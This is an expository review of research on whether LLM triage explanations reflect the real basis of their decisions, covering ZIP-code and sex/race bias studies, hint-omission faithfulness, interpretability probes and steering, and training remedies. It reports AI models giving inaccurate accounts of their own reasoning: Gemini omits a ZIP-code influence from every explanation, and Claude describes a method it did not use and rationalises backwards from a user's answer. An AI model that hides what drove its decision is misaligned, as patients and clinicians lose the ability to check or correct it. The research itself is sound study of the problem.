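Patients sometimes mention where they live when they describe their symptoms. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested whether this affects triage and whether the explanations mention it. Every message described the same symptoms: two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, nausea on most mornings, and seeing spots. These can be signs of raised pressure inside the skull. An added sentence gave a ZIP code from either a high-income or a low-income area, and the study used six pairs of these areas.

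Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 75.1% of patients from the low-income areas to the emergency room, compared with 63.7% from the high-income ones, a difference of 11.4 points. The rate was higher for the low-income area in all six pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no difference, and GPT-5.4-mini showed a small difference that was inconsistent between pairs.

Wong then searched 2,100 explanations that Gemini gave for messages containing ZIP codes. None mentioned income, cost, access to care, location or the ZIP code. They cited the same worrying symptoms whatever Gemini advised. If low-income ZIP codes only ever changed the advice toward referral, about 11 in every 100 low-income patients were referred because of their ZIP code, and no one could tell from the explanations which patients these were.

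When the message stated the patient's circumstances, all three models' recommendations changed, though GPT-5.4-mini's changed only slightly. Gemini sent 23% of patients who lived in "one of the nicer postcodes" to the emergency room and 73% of those in public housing. Its average severity rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10, so the patients' circumstances seem to have changed where Gemini sent them but not how ill it rated them. About a quarter of the explanations contained a word related to cost, access or insurance, but Wong found that almost all of these mentions were incidental.

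This is the most direct evidence of omission in triage, but it comes from one researcher and one set of symptoms. A pilot test using abdominal pain was uninformative because the model sent every patient to the emergency room. ZIP codes also differ in racial composition and population density, so Gemini may not have been responding to income, but the ZIP code still changed its advice, and Gemini left it out of its explanations.

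### Swapping the patient's sex or race

Larger studies have tested the effect of changing the patient's sex or race. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Young and Matthews took 9,346 emergency cases from a Boston hospital's records and made a second version of each with the opposite gender and a matching first name. They then had five models assign ESI levels to both versions. The level differed between the two versions in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

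Random variation could account for much of this. The researchers ran identical cases twice for only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the level changed in 2 of 499. But their "blind" condition gives a rough check on the other models. It removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case, which should have left two identical texts.

| Model | Level differed after the gender swap | Level differed in the blind condition | Changes that disadvantaged the woman, per change that disadvantaged the man |
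|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Nemotron's 43.8% is poor evidence of gender bias, because its answers varied even more when there was no gender to react to. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models were sensitive to gender beyond random variation, but they rely on a 5% threshold chosen in advance. Their later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), applies a stricter rule, under which a rate of change below a model's own run-to-run variation can't be attributed to the patient's identity. It covered 17 models, and in the larger of its two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

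The direction of the changes is better evidence. Random variation should disadvantage women and men about equally, but DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level 91 times and the man 10 times. The imbalance disappeared in the blind condition.

The prompt asked each model for a brief justification, but Young and Matthews report no analysis of what the justifications contained. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore gives good evidence of bias in some models but does not test whether their justifications conceal it. A researcher could start testing this with the 101 chest-pain pairs in which DeepSeek's level changed. They would have to check whether each justification gives the patient's sex as a reason for the level or only mentions it, as one that begins "This 59-year-old woman" does.

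In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025), Lee, Shang and colleagues made twelve versions of each patient record, one for each combination of two sexes and six races. GPT-4o mini assigned Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men 3.05. The researchers compared only the average levels and did not check whether any explanations mentioned sex or race.

The two studies disagree about step-by-step reasoning. Lee and colleagues report that it consistently reduced bias, although for GPT-4o the combined effect of sex and race became statistically significant only when the model reasoned step by step. *EQUITRIAGE* found that with step-by-step reasoning, the triage level differed more often between the paired versions for four of the five models. The studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. An average can stay the same while individual patients'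 levels rise and fall, and a count of changed levels also includes random changes, which may become more common when a model writes more before answering. Neither result shows whether the reasoning mentioned the patient's sex or race.

Bias can also appear in an explanation when the recommendation stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a model that, after learning a patient's background, adds assumptions about their lifestyle or whether they will take their medicine. A study that records only triage levels would miss this too.

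### When sex or age is a good reason

A change in triage level after a swap isn't always a fault. Young and Matthews left pregnancy-related, testicular and similar complaints out of their paired comparisons because swapping the patient's gender would have made no medical sense. They also warn that removing age takes away information that triage needs. Lee and colleagues would generally keep sex and race out of triage, but note that some illnesses produce different symptoms in women and men.

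| Factor | Patient | Should it affect the level? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | A 25-year-old with sudden pain low in the abdomen | Yes. A woman might have an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding |
| Age | A patient with a fever and no other symptoms | Yes. In a three-week-old baby, fever can be the only sign of a serious infection |
| Sex | A 58-year-old with chest pressure spreading to the arm | No. Acute coronary syndrome is possible in either sex, which is enough for ESI level 2 |
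| ZIP code | A patient with Wong's headache symptoms | No. The symptoms need urgent assessment in anyone |

In the first two cases, a good explanation would name the factor, such as "She is 25 and could be pregnant." Leaving it out makes the explanation worse, but the level is still right, and a nurse can see the patient's age and sex. In the other two cases, the factor shouldn't have affected the level, and leaving it out makes the mistake harder to find.

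Some conditions are more common in some racial groups, so a model's use of race needs particular care. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) argues that a model judging a patient's risk from that patient's own history shouldn't rely on broad correlations with race. If the model does use race, its explanation should include that.

Access to care is the hardest case. An uninsured patient in the United States may be unable to see a specialist next week, while an emergency department has to treat them. Wong accepts that sending such a patient to the emergency department may be the right decision. But a ZIP code describes only a neighbourhood, and a patient who lives there may have excellent insurance. A clinician who took access into account would normally say so, and the patient could correct a wrong assumption.

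### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers have concluded too much from explanations that omit a hint. Any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so such an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and may still correctly report other factors that produced the answer. The paper's title is a reply to a 2025 preprint of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and Arcuschin, 2026), which warns against relying on a chain of thought without further checks.

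To tell the two apart, they had several open models answer each hinted question 128 times. If a model had merely left the hint out for brevity, they reasoned, some of the other explanations should mention it. Suppose that *n* of the answers switch to the hinted option and *m* of their explanations mention the hint. The researchers' measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* explanations drawn from the *n* mentions it:

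faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Google's small Gemma 3 model scored close to 0.9 with 16 explanations, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an answer, more explanations hardly helped any of the three. For Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, more explanations helped with all three kinds of hint, and most with the professor's opinion.

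Gemma could score 0.9 even if most of its explanations left out the hint. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 will do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A patient or nurse normally sees only one explanation, which at that rate would leave out the hint about seven times in eight. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with *k* points to incompleteness, since occasional, random mentions of the hint wouldn't produce it. But the formula rises with *k* whenever some explanations mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason. A mention rate near zero would be enough to explain the flat results for the other hints.

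The scoring is another reason for doubt. An AI judge decided which explanations mentioned the hint. When the researchers checked its decisions by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it had found only 31% of the real mentions. False mentions accumulate as *k* grows. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on explanations with no hint words and got the same results, but they don't report doing this for faithful@k.

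Their second argument is stronger. It uses mediation analysis, a way of splitting an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint, and let *c* and *c*ₕ be the chains of thought the model writes for each. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

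direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers gave the model the question without the hint, followed by a chain it had written when the hint was there but that never mentioned it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, these chains still raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on every set of questions, often by about as much as the hint did directly. The written reasoning was therefore part of how the hint affected the answer, not just a justification added afterwards.

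In triage, for example, a family doctor's letter might suggest a pulled muscle. The model's reasoning then focuses on the heavy box the patient lifted yesterday, mentions the sweating only briefly, and arrives at level 4. Each sentence might be true, and the reasoning did lead to the level, but the letter determined which facts received attention. A nurse who knew this might look at the sweating again. It makes little difference to her whether the explanation counts as incomplete or unfaithful.

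### When the missing factor matters to a clinician

All clinical explanations leave things out. A nurse who writes "chest pain, sweating, level 2" doesn't record the dozens of other things she noticed, and nobody calls her note dishonest. An omission matters if the missing information would lead the reader to check a fact, discount an opinion or change the level. If a ZIP code influenced the recommendation, leaving it out would clearly matter. The same is true of a remark from the family, which shifted some of ChatGPT Health's borderline answers.

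Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests treat some factors behind a decision as more important than others, because an explanation that omits the hint fails even if it reports everything else accurately. This is a fair criticism of hint tests as a general measure of faithfulness, but in triage some factors already matter more. The ESI specifies which findings should determine the level, so it is more important to mention an influence from outside that list than a fifth supporting symptom. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests usefully measure whether a model reports a known influence, which is most of what a hospital would want to find out about a triage system.

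Their argument does show that an explanation can leave out a factor and still give true reasons, though people often assume otherwise. In Wong's test, Gemini also sent almost two-thirds of patients from high-income areas to the emergency room, so the headache and blurred vision were probably the main reasons for the recommendation. The explanations seem to have been right about the symptoms but left out the effect of the ZIP code.

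But the ZIP code doesn't seem to have been left out for lack of space. By Zaman and Srivastava's reasoning, an influence omitted for brevity should appear in some of the repeated explanations, but 2,100 explanations never mentioned the ZIP code. Gemini didn't send some patients from high-income areas to the emergency room, although their symptoms needed urgent assessment. Asking it again would not have helped them, because they couldn't have learned from its explanations that a poorer address would have improved their chances of getting that assessment.

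## What does looking inside the model show about the basis of a triage decision?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers had traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method. One part of the model's activity estimated that the sum was near 92. Another part worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95.

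The model's explanation described the method taught in schools, and nobody could have told from reading it that the model had done the sum differently. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to do them through a separate process.

The same could happen in triage. Hint tests can expose an influence such as Wong's ZIP codes, but only if someone thinks to vary it. Examining a model's internal activity might reveal the basis of an answer directly, including influences that nobody suspected.

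### Three tools

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the model's internal activity. A single number rarely means anything by itself.

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one piece of information in the lists. To build one for medical hazards, researchers run a few hundred labelled cases through the model, record the numbers at one layer, and fit a formula such as

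P(hazard) = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of numbers for a case, *w* is a list of weights the probe learns from the labels, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The researchers test the probe on cases they held back.

A sparse autoencoder converts each list of numbers into a much longer list of features, often 16,000 or more, most of which are zero at any moment. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, but name each one by looking at the text that activates it. In one small model, a feature is most active on the word "blood" in "white blood cell count".

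Steering changes the model's internal activity while the model is running. Researchers add a chosen pattern to that activity, or suppress a feature, and see whether the output changes. This can show that information affects the answer, which a probe can't do because it detects only whether the information is present.

### A diagnosis traced from symptoms to answer

Lindsey and colleagues also provide the best medical example of these methods. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to ask about. Its answer was visual disturbances, and its stated reason was that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

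The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis active in the model. In this case, the model's stated reason included something that helped produce its answer.

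In a less clear case, a 45-year-old man had become tired and breathless over a month, and his ankles were swelling. The model would have asked about chest pain, and it listed his symptoms as signs of possible heart trouble. Features for acute coronary syndrome supported that answer, but none of the symptoms in the prompt did much to activate them, and the trace didn't show what had.

Both examples are textbook cases, and the researchers deliberately published their successes. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method works on a simplified copy of the model, so each trace is a hypothesis until steering the original model confirms it. The researchers warn readers not to take the preeclampsia case as a reason to trust medical answers without an expert.

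### Can steering correct missed hazards?

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, applied probes and steering to triage on a larger scale. A physician wrote 200 of their 400 cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 of the 400 cases contained a hazard that required action.

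Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, replied to each case in free text, and software searched the replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "same day". By this measure, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and correctly did not flag 84.4% of the harmless cases.

A probe on the same model's internal activity did far better, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%. This means it scored a hazardous case higher than a harmless one about 98 times in 100. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1 from 98.2 and describe the result as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

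They then tried four ways to close the gap. The first used Steerling-8B, a model built around 33,732 labelled medical concepts so that users could inspect and adjust them. The other three used Qwen.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
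| Activation patching at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| "Truthfulness" steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling result is odd because the best setting switched the hazard concepts off. Switching off random concepts corrected more misses (26 of 85) and lost about as many detections (29 of 47), so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general rather than from changing how it handles hazards.

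The sparse autoencoder identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but amplifying the top 20 had no effect. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensated. The autoencoder may also have been poor. They had to train it from scratch on the 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, which is a lot for a method meant to isolate a few concepts. They accept that a better autoencoder might work.

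The last two methods are nearly the same, since both push the model's activity in the direction that separates detected hazards from missed ones, at neighbouring layers. At a strength of 1, each caused as many new misses as it corrected. With truthfulness steering at a strength of 10, the model detected 15 more hazards overall but still missed 76% of those it had originally missed. These counts cover only the 144 hazards, so they don't show how many harmless messages the steering turned into false alarms. False alarms matter because a method that pushed every reply towards "hazard" would also correct misses.

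### How much of the 53-point gap is real?

The subtraction combines two different quantities. AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, regardless of the cut-off, while sensitivity is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off. A system could rank every hazard above every harmless case, for an AUROC of 100%, and still have a sensitivity of 45% because its cut-off was too strict.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme example in a test of logic. A very small model had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes every time and so scored exactly 50%, although a probe on its activity had an AUROC of 0.96. Most of the information the probe found was also available without looking inside the model. The probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" already ranked the conclusions well (AUROC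 0.89), and adjusting only the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81%. Qwen might similarly have given urgent advice a higher probability in response to the hazards, but not high enough to change its replies. A keyword search couldn't detect that.

A fairer comparison uses accuracy for both the probe and the model's replies. The probe classified 96.3% of the 400 cases correctly and the replies 70.3%, a gap of 26 points. The gap can be larger even when both figures use the same measure. *MedProb* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about medical images, reports 85.4% for a probe and 41.8% for the answers of one model, Med-Flamingo-9B. For a newer model, the gap was smaller, with 90.1% for the probe and 81.7% for the answers.

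The keyword search also made Qwen look worse than it was. The prompt said that a care coordinator had passed on the message, so the model often wrote phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which weren't on the list. With a better list, sensitivity rose to 72.9%, and the gap shrank to 25 points by the researchers' calculation. They disclose this among their limitations, but the abstract gives only the original 53-point gap. At least 21 of the hazards concerned privacy rather than urgent symptoms, and a good reply to a privacy problem might not tell anyone to call a doctor.

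### Did the probe detect danger or writing style?

The physician-written cases and the real messages contained very different proportions of hazards.

| Source | Hazards | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A rule that called every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right 320 times out of 400 (80%), which is better than the model's replies, without using any medical knowledge. Its AUROC would be 0.83. A physician's invented cases probably read differently from patients' messages, so the probe may have learned the difference in style.

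Style can't explain all of the probe's accuracy, though. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one hazard and one harmless case, that the probe ranks correctly. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 such pairs here, so an AUROC of 98.2% means the probe ranked about 660 wrongly. In 11,232 pairs, both cases came from the same source, so knowing the source would not help. Even if all 660 errors fell among these same-source pairs, the probe would have ranked about 94% of them correctly.

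The same arithmetic gives much less assurance about real messages, which contained only 12 hazards. The probe's AUROC on them could be as low as 0.70 without changing the overall figure. A clinic would use such a probe on real messages, so researchers should report results for the two sources separately.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. For one model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.598 when the researchers removed the positive X-rays that showed a drain, so the probe had partly been detecting the tube. On a second set of X-rays it reached 0.851, which suggests that it had also detected something about the lung.

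Another reason to doubt that the triage probe found knowledge is that its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first of the 28 layers, where the model has done very little processing. The probe averaged the activity over all the words of a message, so at that depth it was probably responding mostly to which words appeared. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, probes did little better than chance in the first few layers and reached 0.95 only by layer 16, as one would expect if the model had to work out the answer. A probe trained on the words of the triage messages alone might have done nearly as well as one trained on Qwen's activity, in which case the 98.2% would reflect the wording of the messages more than the model's processing.

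### The moment of choosing a letter

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examines where inside a model the answer format affects triage. The researchers gave three small open models each of the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study, rewritten as patients' messages, once alone and once followed by instructions to choose a letter from A to D. They trained probes to detect whether the emergency department was an acceptable answer, first from the model's activity over the case text and then from its activity just before the reply began.

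| Model | AUROC over the case text | AUROC just before the reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 55.0% / 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 81.7% / 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 75.0% / 68.3% |

(In each cell, the first figure is for the letter format and the second for free text.)

The case text yielded the same information about urgency in both formats, which was almost inevitable because these models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the case can't alter the activity over it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees some of the similarity. Putting the instructions first would better test whether the format changes how a model represents the patient.

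The activity just before the reply is more informative. Urgency was harder to detect there in every model, although the drop in the 4B model could be due to chance. It was also harder to detect before free-text replies, so the drop doesn't explain why the two formats gave different results.

To find out what influenced the letter, the researchers identified three features in each model that were active on medical text and rarely on anything else. At the point of choosing, these were inactive in all 60 cases in all three models. For the two Gemma models, they also calculated how strongly each active feature pushed towards each letter:

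contribution = a × (d · u)

Here *a* is how active the feature is, *d* is the pattern it adds to the model's activity, and *u* is the pattern that raises the score of that letter. Features that were most active on the answer instructions accounted for 93.2% of the total in the 4B model and 91.9% in the 12B model, while the three medical features accounted for none of it.

The evidence doesn't show that these models ignored the patient when they chose a letter, and the researchers don't claim that it does. The three features studied are a tiny fraction of the 16,384 available, and they distinguish medical text from other text, not urgent cases from minor ones. The calculation also covers only a feature's direct effect on the letters and leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

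The 91.9% figure has another weakness, because it adds up pushes towards all four letters. A feature that raises A, B, C and D equally would count heavily, even though it would only make the model answer with a letter, without affecting which one. Lindsey and colleagues found many such features in arithmetic, where they promote numbers in general without helping to decide which number. The appendix to the paper that reports the 91.9% has a more relevant figure, the share of the gap between the chosen letter and the runner-up. On that measure, features that peaked in the case text accounted for 23% in the 12B model, up from 8%. In the 4B model, their contribution was not distinguishable from zero.

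Fraile Navarro and colleagues also don't know what the features tied to the instructions represent. The instructions include the option of going to the emergency room now, so a feature active there might well reflect how suitable that option is for the patient. Results from a second tool, which produces short written descriptions of a model's activity, support this caution. In all 60 cases, its descriptions of the 12B model at the point of choosing were mainly about the quiz format but also mentioned medical content.

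The steering results were inconclusive. Suppressing the features most closely tied to the format, or pushing the 4B model's activity away from the letter format, changed at most 2 of 60 answers. The suppression removed only about 0.4% of the activity at a typical token, so it may have been too weak to have an effect.

### Why a model may not use information it contains

A model's activity has to preserve many details of a case because any of them could matter for a later word, but only some of them affect a given answer. Similarly, anyone can read a patient's blood type if it is recorded in a triage note, but this doesn't show that the nurse considered it when she chose the triage level. A probe is also a separate classifier with its own training, and it may combine the numbers in the model's activity in a way that no later part of the model does.

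In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the model's internal activity distinguished emergency-level cases with an AUROC of 0.95, and still 0.87 just before it chose a letter. Yet it got none of the four clear emergencies right in either format. The researchers reshuffled the letters in every possible way to test whether the model simply preferred one of them. It chose the emergency department in two of 1,380 reshuffled prompts, although that was an acceptable answer for 28 of the 60 patients.

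A probe can also miss information that the model uses. In Qwen3-8B, the probe found no trace of urgency just before the reply, but the model chose an acceptable letter 75% of the time, so it must have been using information about the patient that the probe didn't detect. The probe may have missed it because the sparse autoencoder it relied on lost about a third of Qwen's activity.

Steering tests more directly whether a model uses the information it holds, but a null result is hard to interpret. If the model holds the same information in several places, suppressing it in one may change nothing. Deleting one vital sign at a time has the same problem. Some steering experiments do have an effect, however. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, found patterns for 17 broad groups of disease in 11 open models. Steering the Qwen models along these patterns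 produced a small but real gain of 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases.

### Checking one stated reason

Neither triage study tested the models' explanations. Basu and colleagues searched the replies for key phrases, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues scored the level of urgency. Their results concern how models miss hazards, or why the format matters. How well a model does on either count doesn't show whether the reasons it gives are honest.

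In principle, researchers could test the explanation directly. For the man with chest pressure, they would look for features that represent the arm pain, the sweating and his wife's remark. They would suppress these features, separately and together, and measure how the probability of level 2 changed. For comparison, they would also suppress unrelated features by the same amount. If the probability fell only when they suppressed the symptoms, that would support the explanation, but a fall when they suppressed the wife's remark would mean the explanation had left something out.

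A model may have a feature for an inference such as "this could be acute coronary syndrome", as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for preeclampsia. This method could then test that inference, which deleting words from the note can't do. The method can also detect when a model reasons backwards from an answer it was given. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model a calculation it couldn't do, along with an answer that the user claimed to have found. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but internally it derived the intermediate result from the user's answer. A family doctor's letter could influence a triage explanation in a similar way.

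A positive result would show that a cited finding contributed to one decision about one patient, but not that the explanation was complete, because current methods capture too little of the model's activity to rule out other influences. A negative result would be even weaker evidence, since the researchers might have missed the relevant features. Lindsey and colleagues knew roughly what they were looking for in the backwards calculation, and they say that an unsuspected influence would be harder to find.

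Most hospitals couldn't run the test. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet receives only text and can't record or alter the activity that produced it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that auditors need access to a model's internals to find the root cause of its errors, which at present generally means relying on the vendor. A hospital could run and examine an open model on its own computers, but it couldn't use the results to judge whether to believe a different model's explanations.

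## Can training or system design make the reasons more trustworthy?

A hospital that can't look inside a commercial model can still ask how its developers trained it and what they built around it. One simple remedy is to ask for shorter explanations, which contain fewer invented details. Researchers have also trained models on nurses' reasons, supplied them with guidelines, and had them generate arguments for both sides. Most of these changes improved the triage levels or how the explanations read. The strongest guarantee about where a level came from requires something other than the language model to make the final decision.

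### Training on reasons as well as levels

In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, the largest with 800 million parameters, on records of about 171,000 calls to Health Link 811, a telephone advice line in Alberta, Canada. For each call, a nurse had written a note, chosen one of 12 levels of care, and recorded a reason.

In use, the model first reads the note and outputs a triage level. It then reads the note again, together with that level, and writes a reason. Developers usually train the second step using only correct levels, but in use the model has to explain its own level, which is sometimes wrong. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

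Reason2Decide trains the model to write reasons first, and then trains it on levels and reasons together. In this second stage it uses scheduled sampling, which means that the model increasingly practises with its own predicted levels. If *t* is the share of the second stage completed, the probability of supplying the model's own level is

π(t) = 0 for t < 0.05, and then the smaller of 0.9 and (t − 0.05) / 0.6

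The largest model trained with Reason2Decide reached a macro F1 of 60.6, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives all 12 levels equal weight. The best rival training method reached 59.4, and Qwen-3-32B, a much larger model without this training, reached 28.0. An AI judge also rated how well each reason justified the level the model gave. Reason2Decide averaged 4.43 out of 5, and the best rival averaged 4.19. The two scored almost the same on whether the content of the reason came from the note (4.80 and 4.81). The method therefore seems to make explanations slightly more coherent but no better grounded in the note.

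Scheduled sampling may not be the cause of the coherence. When the researchers removed it from their mid-sized model, F1 fell from 59.9 to 57.3, but the reasons' similarity to the reference reasons barely changed. They don't report the judge's coherence ratings for this comparison. The training target is another reason for doubt, because even when the model practises with a wrong level, it has to reproduce the reason for the correct one. If it wrongly predicts home care for a gasping infant, training rewards it for writing that the infant needs immediate evaluation, which is medically sound but doesn't explain why the model chose home care.

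Hasan and colleagues judged the reasons partly by their similarity to the reference reasons, but similarity can't show what caused the model's answer. In their example of the gasping infant, Reason2Decide chose the emergency department and matched the reference reason word for word. But it chose the level before it wrote the reason, so it could have based the choice on some other phrase in the note and still written the same reason.

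A language model, rather than a nurse, wrote many of the reference reasons. For the main experiments, the researchers gave it each note and the level the nurse had chosen, and asked it to explain the choice. In one call about abdominal pain, the nurse's recorded reason was constant mild to moderate pain for more than two hours. The language model also cited bowel changes and recent confusion. These explanations are post-hoc rationalisations of the nurse's decision, and the triage model learned to imitate them.

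### Supplying guidelines and past cases

Retrieval-augmented generation adds relevant documents to the prompt before the model answers. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* describes a system, MECR-RAG, that retrieves from two sources. The model, DeepSeek-V3, picks up to two sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines, and the software finds similar patients among 3,000 records from the same hospital. The model proposes one triage level from its own assessment of risk, one from the guidelines and one from the past cases. It then chooses a final level and states which source it weighted most heavily.

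On 236 real patients, MECR-RAG exactly matched the triage level set by a consensus of senior nurses in 80.2% of cases, compared with 54.2% for the same model without retrieval. When the researchers grouped the five levels into three bands, over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%. MECR-RAG under-triaged three patients, and the model without retrieval under-triaged four. Going by the published figures, though, all three of MECR-RAG's under-triaged patients needed immediate care, while none of the other four did.

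A citation helps a nurse check a medical claim against the guideline. Grounding could get worse, because the prompt now contains other patients' histories and a detail from one of them might appear in the explanation. The study didn't evaluate the explanations, so it measured neither effect.

A model can cite a real guideline that had no effect on its decision. Suppose MECR-RAG assesses the man with chest pressure and retrieves a guideline section that puts him in category 2, along with several similar past cases that were also category 2. The model might copy the level from those cases and cite the guideline because it sounds more authoritative. The citation would be relevant and support the right level, but the model would have chosen the same level even if the guideline had put him in a different category.

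This could easily happen, because past cases had a strong influence and, on their own, improved accuracy more than the guidelines did. The levels recorded in those cases also came from routine triage and were not reviewed later. The comparison shows that the retrieved material affects the levels on average, but it can't identify what determined one patient's level. To find out, an experimenter could change "category 2" to "category 3" in the retrieved guideline section, leave everything else unchanged, and run the case several times. If the level never changed, the cited section probably had little effect on it. The model's statement about which source mattered most needs the same test.

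### Arguing for both outcomes

Jang and colleagues designed TRIAGE to argue for both possible outcomes before estimating a patient's risk of death or sepsis. They did so after finding that when the open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned in the ordinary way before predicting whether patients would die, its confidence was at least 99.98% for all 3,228 patients, which made the scores useless for deciding who was sicker. In 71.7% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", and the answer repeated it.

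In TRIAGE, the software therefore reads the probability that the model gives each outcome after the two arguments, rather than having the model write a verdict. In one comparison, training on both arguments gave an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.864 for training without any reasons and 0.838 for training on one-sided arguments.

Two clinicians rated explanations for 30 patients on a five-point scale. They found the two-sided version more helpful than the one-sided version (4.55 against 3.93) and about equally correct (4.35 against 4.32). They rated GPT-5.1's explanations highest overall, although it predicted deaths less accurately than TRIAGE. An AI judge found severe fabrications, such as measurements that were not in the record, in 1.3% of 1,000 TRIAGE explanations.

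The best evidence for faithfulness is still the deletion test, which showed that the predictions depended on the cited measurements. Unlike a comparison with a nurse's text, this test uses the model's own output. But Jang and colleagues ran it only on TRIAGE, so it doesn't show that arguing both sides made the explanations more faithful. A model trained on one-sided arguments might have done as well.

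Leaving out the verdict also leaves out the explanation of why one argument outweighed the other. If someone adapted the design to triage levels, a nurse would see the arguments for level 2 and level 3 but not why the system chose one over the other. She might still find the arguments useful as a prompt for her own judgement.

### Changing the prompt

Rewording a prompt takes far fewer resources than training a model. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested several prompts on 20 medical exam questions. They changed one concept at a time, such as a symptom, and measured how far the answers shifted. They then calculated how well these shifts correlated with each concept's importance in the explanations. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

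GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 0.17 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 0.06 when it answered first and explained afterwards, while LLaMA-8B's rose from 0.29 to 0.42. Of the 18 confidence intervals in the main medical results, 16 include zero, so the study is too small to justify recommending any prompt. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised LLaMA-8B's score from 0.02 to 0.29. McMillan and colleagues warn that the gain may partly reflect tidier answers, which are easier to score.

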